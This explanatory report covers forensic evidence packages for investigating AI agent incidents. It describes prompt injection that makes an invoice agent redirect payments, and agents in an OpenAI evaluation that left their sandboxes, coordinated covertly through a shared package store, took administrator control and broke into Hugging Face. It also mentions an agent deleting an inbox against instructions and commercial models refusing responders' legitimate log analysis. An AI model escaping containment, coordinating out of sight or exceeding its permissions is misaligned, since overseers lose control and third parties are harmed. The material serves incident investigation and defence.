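# Forensic packages for AI agent incidents: contents, timelines, tracing of causes, impact and control of the evidence

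## What is a forensic package, and why does an AI agent incident need one?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that its text output turns into actions in computer systems, such as sending an email, running a command or paying a bill. Agents sometimes take actions that nobody authorised or that do damage. Investigators then have to work out what happened, but the evidence is usually scattered across log files, memory files, the model provider's servers and the recollections of whoever was on duty. A forensic package is a controlled bundle in which investigators gather the evidence from one incident, their analysis of it, and the records that let a later reader check both.

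A forensic package differs from a folder of logs because it includes a manifest and a chain of custody. The manifest lists every item with its source, the time of collection, the collector and a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if any part of the file changes. The chain of custody records who held, opened, copied or changed each item, and when. Together, they allow someone who was not there, such as an engineer on another team, an insurer or a judge, to check that a file is the same one a responder originally collected.

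"Forensic package" and "provenance walkback" are descriptive labels, not standard terms. A provenance walkback traces back from a harmful action through the recorded inputs and steps that led to it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lays out a process for investigating AI systems after an incident and uses neither phrase. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) describes the same backward tracing as linking actions to their origins. Most of the relevant literature uses the term "AI forensics".

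### How an agent works and what it leaves behind

The model only takes in text and produces text. Separate software, called the harness, does everything else. At each step the harness assembles the context window, which is all the text the model receives at that step: its instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved documents and the results of earlier actions. The model then writes its output, often starting with reasoning known as a chain of thought. The output may contain a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as run a command or send a message. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns an answer without a tool call. The record of one such run is called the transcript.

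An invented case shows why the order of steps matters. A company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. One morning the agent opens an email attachment in which an outsider has hidden instructions to change a supplier's bank details. The model writes a tool call that changes the account number, and the harness carries it out. Three payment calls follow, and 48,000 euros go to the wrong account. This is a prompt injection attack, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. The payments would look ordinary to the bank, and nobody broke into the payment system. To connect the payments to the attachment, an investigator needs to see what the context window contained just before the model wrote the call that changed the account number.

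Gruber and Hilgert tested how much of this evidence survives on an actual machine, using OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They installed it on a virtual machine, had it perform a series of actions, took an image of the disk after each one and compared consecutive images to isolate what each action had left. The transcripts held the most information, since they contain messages, reasoning and tool calls in one file, but the evidence on the disk also had gaps.

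| Part of the agent | What OpenClaw leaves on disk | What is missing or unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its name and version, usage counts, and reasoning text where the provider returns it | Some providers return only summaries or encrypted reasoning |
| Harness | Settings, older backup copies of the settings, runtime logs | The program deletes logs older than 24 hours |
| Context window | Ingredients: the conversation, instruction files, memory files | No lasting copy of the full text that the model received at a given step |
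| Tool calls | Paired entries for request and result, with arguments, output and time | The code that stood behind a tool's name at the time |
| Memory | Plain text files that the agent updates and reads again in later sessions | Edits that a person makes directly, outside the agent's tools |

The log clean-up runs when the program starts, so a restart can destroy evidence. In the invoice case, the transcript would probably contain both the attachment's text and the call that changed the account, if the harness kept the transcript and nobody tampered with it.

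### Forensics beside monitoring, auditing and debugging

Forensics, monitoring, auditing and debugging use the same logs for different purposes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish forensics by three conditions: it happens after an incident, its findings must withstand outside challenge, and the investigator can rarely access the whole system. Monitoring is continuous, and the engineers who do it treat logs as operating data and discard them when they are no longer useful. Auditors examine a model before deployment to assess what it might do. An engineer who is debugging wants to fix the fault and may reasonably change the settings, clear the memory and restart, each of which can remove evidence an investigator would need.

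For the invoice agent, monitoring might raise an alarm about the new payee. An audit would have tested the agent with planted instructions months earlier, and debugging would end with a better filter on attachments. Only a forensic investigation aims to establish that this attachment, at this step, led to this change of account, and to demonstrate it to an insurer who has every reason to doubt it. Access is limited here too, because the company holds the logs but not the model's internals, which the model's provider holds. A regulator may start with only the payments and whatever the company hands over.

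"AI forensics" can also mean using AI to investigate. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a case from July 2026 that fits both meanings. An autonomous agent system had broken into the servers of the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. Staff used their own AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models they tried first refused, because the logs were full of real attack commands and the providers' safety filters could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

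### The conventional phases, and what agents change

Digital forensics had settled procedures long before AI agents existed. *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. During collection, staff identify, label and acquire data while protecting its integrity. During examination, they extract the relevant items. They then analyze these items to answer the questions that prompted the investigation, and report their results, their methods and what remains to be done. The international standard *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (ISO/IEC 27037, 2012) covers only the early steps and stops before analysis. It also distinguishes collection,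 which means gathering physical items, from acquisition, which means copying data. When an agent runs on rented servers, investigators may have no physical items to gather and can only copy data.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use slightly different phases, dividing the process into collection, preservation, analysis and reporting. The difference is mostly in the labels, and Kent and colleagues note that such models differ mainly in their terms and in how finely they divide the process. Still, a separate preservation phase suits agents, because much of the evidence changes or disappears.

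Memory is the plainest example. An agent updates its own memory files and reads them again later, so an agent that keeps running after the incident keeps altering the evidence. The assembled context is harder. The text that the model received at the decisive step may never have existed as a file, and an investigator has to rebuild it from ingredients that have since changed. (Some evidence vanishes sooner still, within a single request.)

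An agent's output can also vary between runs. Gruber and Hilgert repeated identical actions under fixed conditions and got different traces. When asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. They attribute the variation to random sampling inside the model, small differences in the assembled context, and outside services that return different results each time. Settings files and folder layouts were the same on every run, but reasoning, choice of tools and memory entries varied. An investigator can therefore copy a disk twice and get matching hashes, but cannot rerun the agent and expect the same behavior. If the invoice agent ignores the planted instructions when rerun, it may still have followed them the first time.

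A rerun also needs the same model, which the provider may have updated or withdrawn since the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model version, settings and retrieved data that produced it, and they list this as a missing capability. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems but does not define such a link.

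### The Hugging Face incident

The intruder at Hugging Face turned out to be a group of OpenAI's agents. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, with a test called ExploitGym. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never meant to release, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked in sandboxes that should have cut them off from the internet, and OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Agents began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages they could all reach. From 8 July some reached the public internet, where they found exposed Hugging Face credentials. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

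Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigated the incident for the research groups METR and Redwood Research. They estimate that the message board had about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents took part in the attack. They based these estimates on about 1,300 very long transcripts and a copy of the board, which they read largely with the help of AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

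Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert went off inside OpenAI, apparently about something else. A day later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used. The two companies had been investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own evidence.

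### What staff knew in June and July

OpenAI says an internal team had already seen an agent using a message board in late May, along with internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

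It went on for another week, until the volume of agent activity brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that agents had gained administrator control. They took the system offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. On 8 July agents were on the internet again and had built a new message board.

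Much of this work was sound, including saving the evidence before the rebuild, the step that responders most often skip. Yet OpenAI writes that the board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at that time. Preserved storage is evidence, but leaders cannot read a disk image, and they could not have learned from its contents why it mattered.

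The findings also meant more when read together. On their own, the findings of 5 July describe a server break-in, which can be remedied by fixing the vulnerability and rebuilding the server. Read with the observations of May and 27 June, they describe agents in separate runs that kept finding ways to communicate and to leave their sandboxes, which rebuilding a server would not prevent. OpenAI notes that the agents behind the new board had trained while the earlier board and the route to the internet were open.

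A package opened on 27 June and extended on 5 July would have passed the evidence between teams: the preserved storage with its manifest, the June alert, the advice to let the run continue and the reasons for it, and the observation from May. It would also have needed a finding in plain words (agents in separate runs are communicating, and some now have administrator control) and a list of what nobody yet knew, starting with whether any agents had reached outside systems. Kent and colleagues write that sound handling of evidence lets decision makers act with confidence. Such records can easily omit human decisions. For example, OpenAI's table of key events lists what agents did on 26 and 29 June but omits the alert of 27 June, which appears only in the report's narrative.

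It is uncertain whether such a package would have stopped the attack. OpenAI does not explain how responders wrote up the June finding or who received it, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine the company's response. There is also some evidence of a problem beyond missing information, one that no package could fix. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed executives months earlier about poor monitoring of models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that releases stayed on schedule.

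OpenAI's remedies address both the handover and the decision. The company is writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and on who may pause an evaluation. On 27 June the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI now expects the teams on call to pause the activity if its monitors of agents' reasoning raise a severe alert and the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

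## What should the package contain?

No standard yet specifies what a forensic package for an AI agent should contain. AI Investigations, an open resource for AI incident investigators, lists preserving agent sessions, context windows and executed tool calls as an unsolved problem. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 asked for common formats for documenting AI incidents and better preservation of evidence. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST now plans to update its incident-response guide and may add to its log management guide.

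Until then, investigators have to combine lists that researchers, trade journalists and toolmakers wrote for different purposes. Together, the lists give seven kinds of evidence, four pieces of analysis, and four records about the package itself (the case record, the manifest, the list of gaps and the custody log).

### The invoice case in full

In the invented invoice case, the company is a furniture wholesaler that rents its model from an outside provider and runs the harness on its own server. The agent can read the accounts mailbox, edit supplier records and order payments through the company's bank, and it may pay any invoice under 20,000 euros without a person's approval. A written policy says that a clerk must phone a supplier before anyone changes its bank details, but nobody built that check into the software.

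On Tuesday 10 November 2026 an email arrives that appears to come from a timber supplier. The agent opens the attached PDF, which contains the planted instructions, and changes the supplier's account number. It then pays three genuine invoices, for 14,500, 15,500 and 18,000 euros, into the new account. It also writes in its memory file that the supplier has confirmed its new bank details. On Friday the real supplier phones to ask where its money is, and the company opens a case.

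### What each item is for

The case record sets out what the company believes happened, who opened the case and who authorised investigators to copy the data. Authorisation matters because the package will contain colleagues' email and a supplier's bank details. The record also has to classify the incident. In October 2026 three US agencies published practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, since an adversary directed it. By that definition the invoice payments are not a control incident. But on Friday morning nobody at the wholesaler knows whether the agent followed planted text or misread an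 honest invoice. AI Investigations treats classification as the output of an investigation, so the first entry should be provisional and dated, and later entries should not overwrite it.

The manifest lists what the package holds and where each file came from. TRACE, an open-source collection tool, records each file's original path, type, size, hash and time of collection. A manifest needs to name both the tool and a person, but TRACE's sample entry names only the tool.

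Transcripts show what the agent did, step by step. Gruber and Hilgert found that each tool call in OpenClaw's transcripts carries an identifier that its result repeats, so an investigator can match the request to change an account with the reply from the supplier database. The assembled context shows what the model was responding to at that step. The package will usually contain a reconstruction of this context, labelled as one, alongside the material used to build it. Long sessions need extra care because the harness may replace the older part of a conversation with a summary (compaction) when it outgrows the context window, and an instruction to phone suppliers first could be lost. OpenClaw marks in the transcript where compaction occurred.

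The system prompt (the standing instructions that the company gives the agent), the tool list and the configuration show what the agent was meant to do and what it could do. Investigators who look on Friday will find the current versions, but they need the ones from Tuesday. OpenClaw's dated backups of its settings let an investigator take the latest copy from before the incident and compare neighbouring copies to see what changed. The tool descriptions that OpenClaw sent to the model did not survive in full. This loss matters because, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out, an attacker can hide instructions in a tool's description as easily as in an email.

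The package should give the model's exact version and settings, such as temperature, which controls how much the output varies. The wholesaler cannot copy the model itself, but a developer can. The October practices ask developers to preserve model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the surrounding environment as far as an investigation needs them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. When the model is inaccessible, as it may be for a customer, usage and billing records may be the only evidence available, according to *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026).

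Memory files and retrieval stores (searchable collections from which the harness fetches passages for the model) show what the agent carried over from earlier work. In the invoice case, the memory file is also a continuing danger, because the model will see the false note about confirmed bank details when the next invoice from that supplier arrives. Correcting only the supplier record would leave that note in place.

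Permission and approval records show whether the systems allowed an action and whether a person approved it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* recommends including the permissions, tool list, credential scope and policy version in force when the action occurred, and any human approval. It also recommends that software outside the model make and record the decision, so that the record does not depend on the model's own reasoning. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also recommends including any changes to permissions, such as a new service account or a wider scope. At the wholesaler, these records would show that each payment was below the limit and that no clerk saw any of them.

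Logs from the network, the host machine and third parties show what happened outside the agent. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga argues that these logs deserve more weight than the agent's own account, because the receiving system writes its own log. For example, the bank's record of three transfers does not depend on anything the agent wrote.

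The four pieces of analysis depend on this evidence. The timeline puts events in order, the cause analysis explains why they happened, the baseline comparison shows whether the conduct was unusual or outside the rules, and the impact assessment sets out what the agent reached, changed or harmed. Investigators cannot do all of this equally well. Staeves and colleagues rated pairs of questions and evidence by whether existing forensic methods can handle them. They judge that established methods can determine which actions an AI system performed, but that linking those actions to a user's input requires new methods. Gruber and Hilgert are more hopeful and say that investigators can often use the transcript to reconstruct the chain from request to tool call. Both may be right, since a transcript can show that the agent read the attachment before changing the account but may not prove that the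 attachment was the reason for the change.

The list of gaps records what is missing and why. It is easy to leave out, because nothing in the folder shows that a log is missing. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026), Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue describes organisations that were asked for logs and reported three days later that they could not find them or had never stored them. Amazon Web Services (2026) reports that its customers lack logs of prompts and outputs, histories of model versions and traces of agents' decisions. A useful list separates data that nobody recorded, data that a system deleted and data that another company holds, because only the last can still be requested.

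The custody log, finally, records who has handled each item since collection.

### Three inventories compared

Gruber and Hilgert built their inventory by examining a machine on which they ran OpenClaw. They first read its source code to learn where it might store data. They then compared disk images to find files that each action had created, deleted, renamed or modified, and timestamps that had changed. They filtered out the operating system's background activity and checked the remaining changes against the inputs they had given the agent.

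When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so the contents stay on the disk. Transcripts of subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts for smaller tasks, often remain after their index entries are gone. An investigator can also recover earlier versions of a memory file from the transcript, which records the text each time the agent reads or edits the file.

They sort such traces into five groups, called planes: reasoning, identity and configuration, knowledge, communication, and actions. They also grade how far the agent took each action on its own initiative. To test the planes, they took the published findings on two other systems, Microsoft's multi-agent framework AutoGen and the ChatGPT mobile app, and every AI-related trace fitted. This is modest support, because the planes are so broad that it is hard to imagine a trace that wouldn't fit. The empty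 planes are more informative. ChatGPT's app left almost nothing under reasoning or actions, as one would expect from a program that only chats. AutoGen left nothing there either, although it runs real agents. Its runtime logging had been phased out, and the earlier investigators had not treated reasoning or structured action records as kinds of evidence to look for, which a checklist would have prompted them to do.

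A guide for security teams by SC Media, a trade publication, names six "response objects" that responders need during an incident: the prompt and context, the inventory of tools and capabilities, the action log with a decision trace, the record of authority and delegation, the log of outputs and their downstream effects, and a snapshot of the configuration. A decision trace shows, for each step, what the agent had available, what it selected and what came back. The guide prefers this to a record of the model's reasoning, which it says most production systems do not expose. That is a little overstated, because some models that Gruber and Hilgert examined returned their reasoning as plain text, and they found the summaries from another, Gemini 2.5 Flash, comprehensive. It seems sensible to keep reasoning text where it exists but design the package to work without it.

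Ezell and colleagues start with the possible causes of an incident, then identify the evidence that could test them. They draw on the study of human error in fields such as aviation to distinguish three kinds of factor. System factors are the agent's training data, learning methods, system prompt and harness, which stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information the agent encountered on a particular occasion. Cognitive errors are visible failures in observing, understanding, deciding or acting, though the term does not imply a human-like mind.

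They then match each kind of information to the factors it helps identify. Tool documentation, for instance, helps identify only contextual factors. Reasoning text, the model's responses and actions, and log details such as timestamps help identify all three kinds of factor. Besides these, only the system's configuration and access to the system itself help identify cognitive errors, and both are used mainly to reconstruct an incident.

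Their example, EchoLeak, is close to the invoice case. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the harness had failed to filter the email and that Copilot had access to it. They could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the planted commands from a user's request or had distinguished them and complied anyway, which is also the question the wholesaler faces. The two possibilities call for different repairs, and deciding between them would take the activity logs and the reasoning text.

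| Evidence | Gruber and Hilgert | SC Media | Ezell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text the model received | Ingredients only | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning text | Where the provider returns it | As a supplement | Yes |
| Settings and tool list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model version | Yes | Not as a separate item | Yes |
| Memory files | Yes | Not as a separate item | Not as a separate item |
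| Permissions and approvals | Settings, but no approval decisions | Authority and delegation | How the agent gained access to each tool |
| Effects in other systems | Only traces on the agent's own disk | Yes | State of each tool before and after |
| Training data and methods | No | No | Yes |
| Custody log and list of gaps | No | No | No |

All three inventories include the tool calls, the inputs and the configuration, so a package without these is hard to defend. Each list's omissions mostly follow from its purpose. Gruber and Hilgert studied one disk and excluded network traffic and main memory. SC Media expects a company's existing security systems to supply the host and network logs. Ezell and colleagues want to explain incidents, but AI Investigations objects that their framework does not cover agents that pursue their own goals or the weighing of rival hypotheses. *Open Problems in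 AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists how much an incident report needs to contain as one of the field's open questions and describes the analysis of AI incidents as nascent.

A longer inventory, by Dehghantanha and Homayoun, also covers the model's construction and ranges from training data and intermediate copies of the model to the contents of the processor's memory while the model is running. The wholesaler can collect the logs, prompts, stores and settings of its own deployment, and should enter the rest in the list of gaps with the provider's name.

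The three inventories give little room to ordinary company paperwork, which may be their most serious omission. Staeves and colleagues tested their catalogue on the public file of a US investigation into a crash involving an Uber self-driving test car. The file's 44 documents mentioned 30 pieces of evidence about the AI system. Of these, 26 were policies, documentation, audits or monitoring records, and four were records of what the system had sensed, recorded or concluded. None concerned the training of the model. One car crash proves little about language-model agents, but the proportion is striking. Staeves and colleagues recommend starting with this kind of paperwork, which needs no special techniques and often helps to date other findings. In the invoice case, the policy on phoning suppliers belongs in the package next to the permission records, because a reader has to compare the two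 to see that the company had a rule and never enforced it.

### An existing file format

AgentDFIR is a free tool that collects the traces of AI coding agents and similar programs and seals them in a package. One folder contains the original files, each named by its hash, so identical files appear only once. The package also contains a manifest with each file's original location, a log of the collection, a custody log, and a case file that records the operator and the clock and time zone settings. The operator can enter a case number and a reference to the authorisation. Two more folders hold parsed events and findings, which the tool can regenerate from the originals.

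The format distinguishes what an agent wrote from what happened by giving each action one of six labels. "Requested" means that a person asked for the action, "reported" means that the model wrote that it had happened, and "observed" means that the transcript contains a tool call. An action becomes "corroborated" when independent evidence from the machine or the network confirms it, and "contradicted" when such evidence shows that it did not occur. Everything else is "unknown". The change of account at the wholesaler would start as "observed". The tool checks actions against logs from operating systems and security software, so an investigator would probably have to match the bank's record by hand.

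AgentDFIR also records its own failures, such as files it could not open and stretches of a transcript it could not parse. That provides part of a list of gaps, though no tool can list a log that the company never kept. AgentTrace, a separate program, makes a related distinction between showing that nobody edited the evidence and showing that none is missing. (The two are easy to confuse, because the Python package called "agentdfir" installs AgentTrace.)

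Collection tools differ in how much they take. AgentDFIR copies files without redacting or rewriting them. TRACE keeps only files that an analyst can read and skips those classed as noise, including automated backups. The smaller collection is easier to work with, but it could leave out older settings files that an investigator needs to establish which settings were in force on the day of the incident. Nobody knows at the time of collection which files will matter, so taking too much seems safer than taking too little, within what the authorisation allows.

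AgentDFIR is a young project with few visible users; its GitHub page shows six stars. The description of its guarantees comes from its own documentation. Its layout has no designated place for a baseline comparison, an impact assessment or a written analysis of causes. An investigator could adopt the layout without relying on the program.

### Three layers

The most useful feature to adopt is keeping original evidence separate from everything investigators produce from it. A package needs three layers: raw evidence, derived analysis such as timelines and reconstructed contexts, and conclusions.

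The package should contain the original logs as well as the analysis, partly because the analysis may contain errors. Suppose a program misreads a time zone and places the payments before the email, which makes it look as though the attachment couldn't have caused them. Someone can correct the program and run it again if the package contains the original logs, but not if it contains only the converted timeline. The risk grows when AI does much of the reading, as it did for Wijk and colleagues in the Hugging Face case. A model's summary of a transcript is also analysis, so the transcript has to stay available with it.

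Disputes are another reason to separate records from explanations, because an insurer may want to accept the bank's records and reject the wholesaler's explanation of them. AI Investigations describes a case from February 2026 in which an OpenClaw agent deleted large parts of the inbox of an alignment director at Meta, despite an instruction not to act. The usual explanation, that compaction had removed the instruction, comes from the operator's own reconstruction, and nobody else examined it. It may well be correct, but outsiders have no evidence to check it against.

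Each conclusion should name the items that support it, down to the line where possible. AgentDFIR's findings give the file and line number and add no verdict such as "compromise". It also helps to limit each conclusion to one claim. For example, "the agent changed the account number after opening the attachment" and "the planted text caused the change" need different evidence, and a reader who doubts the second should still be able to accept the first.

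### The manifest of the invoice case

The wholesaler's manifest might look like this after the first week. All the details are invented, and the table shows only the first six characters of each hash.

| No. | Item | Source | Collected (UTC), by | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email of 10 November with its PDF attachment | Mail server | 13 Nov, 10:20, IT lead | 7c1e04 |
| 2 | Transcript of the agent's run on 10 November | Agent's server | 13 Nov, 10:34, IT lead | b93af2 |
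| 3 | System prompt, tool list and settings, backup of 2 November | Agent's server | 13 Nov, 10:41, IT lead | 05d8c7 |
| 4 | Agent's memory file as it stood on 13 November | Agent's server | 13 Nov, 10:43, IT lead | e2f61b |
| 5 | Log of changes to supplier records | Supplier database | 13 Nov, 11:15, database administrator | 4a907d |
| 6 | Permissions and payment limit of the agent's account | Payment system | 13 Nov, 11:40, IT lead | c86b3e |
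| 7 | Record of the three transfers | Bank | 13 Nov, 14:05, accounts manager | 1fd52a |
| 8 | Usage record with the model version | Model provider | 16 Nov, 09:30, IT lead | 98e4c0 |
| 9 | Policy on changes to bank details | Company intranet | 16 Nov, 10:10, accounts manager | 6b27f9 |
| 10 | Timeline, version 1, made from items 1, 2, 5 and 7 | Investigator's analysis | 17 Nov, 15:20, investigator | d3508e |

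The first nine items are raw evidence. Item 10 is derived from them, and its entry lists which ones were used so that anyone can rebuild it. For example, the finding that the agent changed the account number after opening the attachment would cite items 1, 2 and 5. Item 4 needs a warning because the file dates from Friday and the agent may have edited it since Tuesday.

The list of gaps for this case would have at least three entries. The harness never saved the text that the model received when it wrote the call, so the investigator has to rebuild it from items 1 to 4. The provider returned only a summary of the model's reasoning. The runtime log for Tuesday is gone, because this harness, like OpenClaw, deletes logs after a day. Gruber and Hilgert point out that a tool call which appears in the log but not in the transcript can suggest that someone tampered with the transcript. Without the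 log, the wholesaler can no longer make that comparison. The supplier database and the bank can partly replace the log, but only for actions that reached them.

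## Which evidence disappears first, and what must be recorded in advance?

Two pieces of evidence in the invoice case were already missing when the incident was discovered. The harness never saved the text that the model received on Tuesday, and its runtime log for that day had expired by Friday, so responders could not recover either. Responders therefore need to know what to copy first, and companies need to know what to record before anything goes wrong.

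### The order of volatility

Investigators call evidence volatile if it disappears quickly, and they try to collect the most volatile evidence first. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (RFC 3227; Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) gives an example order for an ordinary computer: the processor's registers and cache, main memory and network tables, temporary files, the disk, relevant logs on other machines, the physical layout of the network, and archives.

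Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that AI systems need their own order, because how quickly evidence disappears depends more on the stage of the model's work than on the type of storage. Their order has nine levels. The table's last column gives the nearest step in the older order, though the match is rough.

| Level | Evidence | Can an investigator still get it? | Nearest step in RFC 3227 |
|---|---|---|---|
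| 1 | Accelerator memory (the model's intermediate calculations, on specialised chips) | Hardly ever, and only with recording set up beforehand | Registers and cache |
| 2 | The assembled context window | Only if the software logged it | Main memory |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Only if network capture was running | None |
| 4 | Main memory of the machine that runs the agent | Yes, while the process is alive, but few tools can interpret it | Main memory |
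| 5 | Logs of requests and responses | Yes, if logging was on | Disk or remote logs |
| 6 | Retrieval stores | Yes, as they stand on the day of copying | Disk |
| 7 | Traces of the agent's actions, and its memory files | Yes, if the harness keeps them | Disk |
| 8 | Model weights | Yes, for whoever holds them | Disk |
| 9 | Training data and its history | Usually only the original developer | Archives |

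Investigators can't collect the context window or the traffic in transit after an incident, so the top of the table is most useful as a list of what to start recording now.

The order gives no durations, and a particular system may not follow it. Agent memory is near the bottom of the order, for example, but an agent that is still running can rewrite its memory file within minutes. Logs vary even more. Brandy Wityak told Help Net Security that the first evidence to disappear is usually the firewall's record of connections to AI platforms, which is often the clearest evidence of what data left a company and when. It has frequently expired before her team arrives. This is one responder's experience, and she gave no figures. Given her account and the missing logs she described, a simple precaution is to try retrieving last week's logs now to see whether they exist.

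Dehghantanha and Homayoun also describe a "volatility reachability inversion". The evidence that lasts longest, such as weights and training data, is often the most useful for finding a cause, but the model's provider usually holds it. The party that suffered the harm has access mainly to evidence that decays. In their hypothetical example, a financial advice firm's assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can examine its own logs and retrieval store, and can show that a suspicious document in the store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. Only the provider can link the behaviour to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data.

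How much the inversion matters depends on the cause. The wholesaler's best evidence is the attachment and the context window, and it had access to both on Tuesday. If someone had tampered with the model, the wholesaler would need the provider's cooperation, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that there is no standard procedure for providers to disclose such evidence. A customer could try to agree on a procedure in its contract.

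### Recording what the model saw

The action logs that many companies rely on can show what an agent did without showing why. An engineer's blog post, tianpan.co's *Agent Incident Forensics* (2026), describes a refund that a customer never requested. The company can prove from its log which agent issued the refund and when, but it has no way to find out why. In the six days since the refund, staff have edited the prompt four times, switched to another model and rebuilt the document index, and the harness has trimmed the conversation.

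The remedy is to save everything that shaped the action in one record, at the moment of the action. Collecting the pieces later from separate systems leaves doubt about whether they belong together. In the invoice case, the last settings backup before the incident dates from 2 November, so the wholesaler also has to show that nobody changed the settings in the eight days between the backup and the payments.

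The post recommends that companies save the exact text sent to the model. The prompt in a company's source code is only a template, which the harness fills in before sending it. The harness may also shorten the conversation, so a full transcript may include text the model never saw.

Sampling settings, such as temperature, are easy to forget. According to the post, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.4 noticeably changes the spread of outputs, so a rerun at the wrong temperature is a poor test of whether the attachment caused the payments.

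The post says that full capture produces orders of magnitude more data than ordinary logs, which is hard to reconcile with its later claim that the capability costs nothing in normal operation. It does suggest sensible ways to save space and money. The system can store each distinct prompt or tool result once, under its hash, and put only the hash in the record of each step. This also exposes unannounced edits, even if a colleague republishes a changed prompt under the old version number. Older records can move to cheaper storage after a few days or weeks. The post advises against keeping only a random sample of requests, a common way to save money in monitoring, because a discarded request may be the one that a customer disputes. It also suggests indexing records by customer or transaction number, which would have let the wholesaler enter the timber supplier's number on Friday and find every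 step that touched its account.

Privacy is a stronger objection, because prompts contain customers' messages and employees' email. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests that companies that find full prompts too sensitive to store keep a redacted copy, or a hash with the time, user and model. The hash is a weak fallback because nobody can recover the text from it, and it can confirm a reconstructed prompt only if every character is right. For an agent that can move money, it seems better to keep the full text for a limited period and let very few people open it.

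### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the data that software emits about how it runs. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation, such as a call to a model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields for such a call and gives each a requirement level. Only the operation name and provider name are always required. Other fields are required under certain conditions, recommended, or "opt-in", which means they stay empty unless someone turns them on.

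| What to save at each step | Why an investigator needs it | Status in OpenTelemetry's span for a model call |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text the model received | To see whether the planted instructions were in it | Opt-in |
| Retrieved passages, with document versions | To tell a bad document from a bad reading of a good one | Text only, within the opt-in messages |
| Tool definitions | To know what the model could ask for | Opt-in, and not recommended by default because of their size |
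| Tool arguments and results | To see what the agent requested and what came back | Within the opt-in messages |
| Model version | To rerun the right model | Name requested: required if available. Name of the model that answered: recommended |
| Sampling settings | To rerun it in the same way | Recommended. The seed, a number that makes random choices more repeatable, is required if the request includes one |
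| Permissions and approvals | To see whether the rules allowed the action | No field |

The model name a program requests can differ from the name of the model that answers. In OpenTelemetry's examples, a program requests "gpt-4" and the answer comes from "gpt-4-0613". An investigator needs the name of the model that answered, but OpenTelemetry only recommends recording it.

With default settings, the wholesaler's records could show that the agent called a certain model on Tuesday morning and how much text went in and out, but not the attachment's text or the new account number. Even with the opt-in fields on, the software may let users filter or shorten the messages. OpenTelemetry warns that these fields are likely to hold personal data, which is a good reason to leave them off in everyday monitoring. For an agent with access to payments, a company has to decide in advance to turn them on.

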